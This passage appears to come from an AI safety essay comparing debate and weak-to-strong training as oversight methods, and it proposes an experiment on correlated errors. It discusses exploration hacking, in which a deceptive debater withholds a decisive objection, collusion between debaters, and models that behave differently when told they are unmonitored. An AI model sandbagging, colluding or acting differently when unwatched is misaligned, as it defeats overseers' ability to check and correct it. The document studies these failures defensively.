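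Leike therefore seems right about training. Dung and Mai's rating makes more sense after training, because a developer who wants to confirm that the student improved has to judge its answers. If judging answers is as hard as producing them, debate may lose its source of reward, and developers using weak-to-strong training can't check whether it worked. Both problems are serious, but a student trained this way could still have learned the right thing without anyone being able to prove it.

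The other dispute is about deception. Dung and Mai rate debate as resistant to models that become deceptive early in training, citing proofs that honest strategies succeed. But those proofs cover debaters that play well, and a deceptive model might choose to play badly by withholding a decisive objection. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues have no solution to it. They suggest testing whether the judge model has the abilities it would need to deceive people, but they aren't sure this would work for a capable judge.

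Dung and Mai's rating also treats deception and collusion as separate conditions. Developers usually train one model to play both debaters, so if Alice is deceptive, Bob is too, and both may have the same reason to keep quiet. "Unclear" is probably a fairer rating than "no". If the rating should be "yes", the same six conditions threaten both methods, and debate loses the one clear advantage the table gives it as a backup.

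### When each method checks the other

Leike suggests using each method to validate the other. Whether this is circular depends on why the developer trusts the method that does the checking.

Suppose a developer tests both methods on yes/no questions in mathematics. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The developer then uses both on research advice, where each is right only 60% of the time and they usually make the same mistakes. The table shows what could happen on 100 questions in each field.

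| | Mathematics | Research advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 55 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 35 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Agreements that are right | 99% | 61% |

The methods agree on 82 questions in mathematics, where their shared answer is almost always right, and on 90 in research advice, where it is right only 61% of the time. Without an answer key, the developer sees only that agreement has risen and may conclude that the methods work even better in research advice.

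Suppose a developer trusts debate because it worked in mathematics, then uses it to confirm that weak-to-strong training still works outside mathematics. This check is circular because it assumes that debate generalizes beyond mathematics in order to show that weak-to-strong training does. Testing both methods in more fields where answers can be checked would help, but both would still have to generalize to fields where answers can't be checked.

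If the two methods give opposite answers, at least one is wrong, whatever fields the developer tested them in. Disagreement can therefore reveal an error even when agreement is poor evidence that all is well. To settle a disagreement, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on either method, such as a completed experiment or weeks of work by specialists. Buhl and colleagues similarly hope to combine debate with independent arguments from behavioural tests and from models' internal workings, so that a safety case could still hold if any one of them were flawed.

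### An experiment that could decide

Whether one method can back up the other is partly an empirical question. Goel and colleagues studied both AI judges and weak-to-strong training, but they didn't compare the errors of a model trained by debate with those of a weak-to-strong student on the same questions. An experiment that did so could run as follows:

1. Researchers tune both methods on competition mathematics and code, then fix all the settings.
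2. They choose a field that they kept out of the tuning and write 1,000 true or false statements in it.
3. They train one copy of a strong model by debate and another by weak-to-strong training, with the same weaker model as judge and supervisor.
4. They record which statements each copy gets wrong.
5. They repeat the experiment with judges and supervisors from different families of models.

Machine-checked mathematics could supply the answers in step 2. AI systems can now prove theorems that people could not, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof, can confirm the results. Researchers could take some of these theorems, alter others until they can be formally proved false, and present both kinds in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers would then know the answers to questions that no human judge could work out.

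Suppose each copy gets 200 of the 1,000 statements wrong. If their errors are independent, the copies should share about 40 errors. If the errors have a common cause, they might share 150. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures overlap as the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number where at least one is wrong. That is 11% for 40 shared errors and 60% for 150. The measure excludes questions that both models get right, so high accuracy doesn't obscure shared failures.

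Some overlap would come from difficulty alone. If half of the statements are easy, with an error rate of 5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 35%, each copy still gets 200 wrong. But even if the copies' errors are independent within each half, both will be wrong on about 62 or 63 statements rather than 40. The researchers would need to allow for this before attributing the overlap to the methods. They could also train a third copy on correct answers. Statements that this copy also gets wrong may be beyond the model, while statements that only it gets right suggest a failure of supervision.

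Errors in the answer key can also create false overlap, because two models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) considers this problem for models that estimate unfamiliar quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible errors, but removing those questions hardly changed the overlap. Machine-checked proofs should reduce the problem further, although someone could still mistranslate a formal statement into ordinary language.

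Step 5 would help separate the possible causes. If the overlap fell sharply when the supervisors came from other model families, the likely cause would be similarity between the models. If it stayed high, the cause might be the move to a new field or something about the strong model. The researchers could then give the shared errors to other checks, such as specialists with a week for each statement, and count how many they caught. A common cause of error is much less dangerous if other checks usually reveal it.

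Results from mathematics might not hold for research advice, so researchers could also ask both copies to predict the results of AI experiments that nobody has run yet, then run the experiments. Testing ordinary models would also reveal little about scheming, because a model might realize that every question in the study has a checkable answer. The researchers could include a model trained like the one in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' experiment, tell it that some sessions are unmonitored, and see whether debate or weak-to-strong training exposes the difference in its behaviour.
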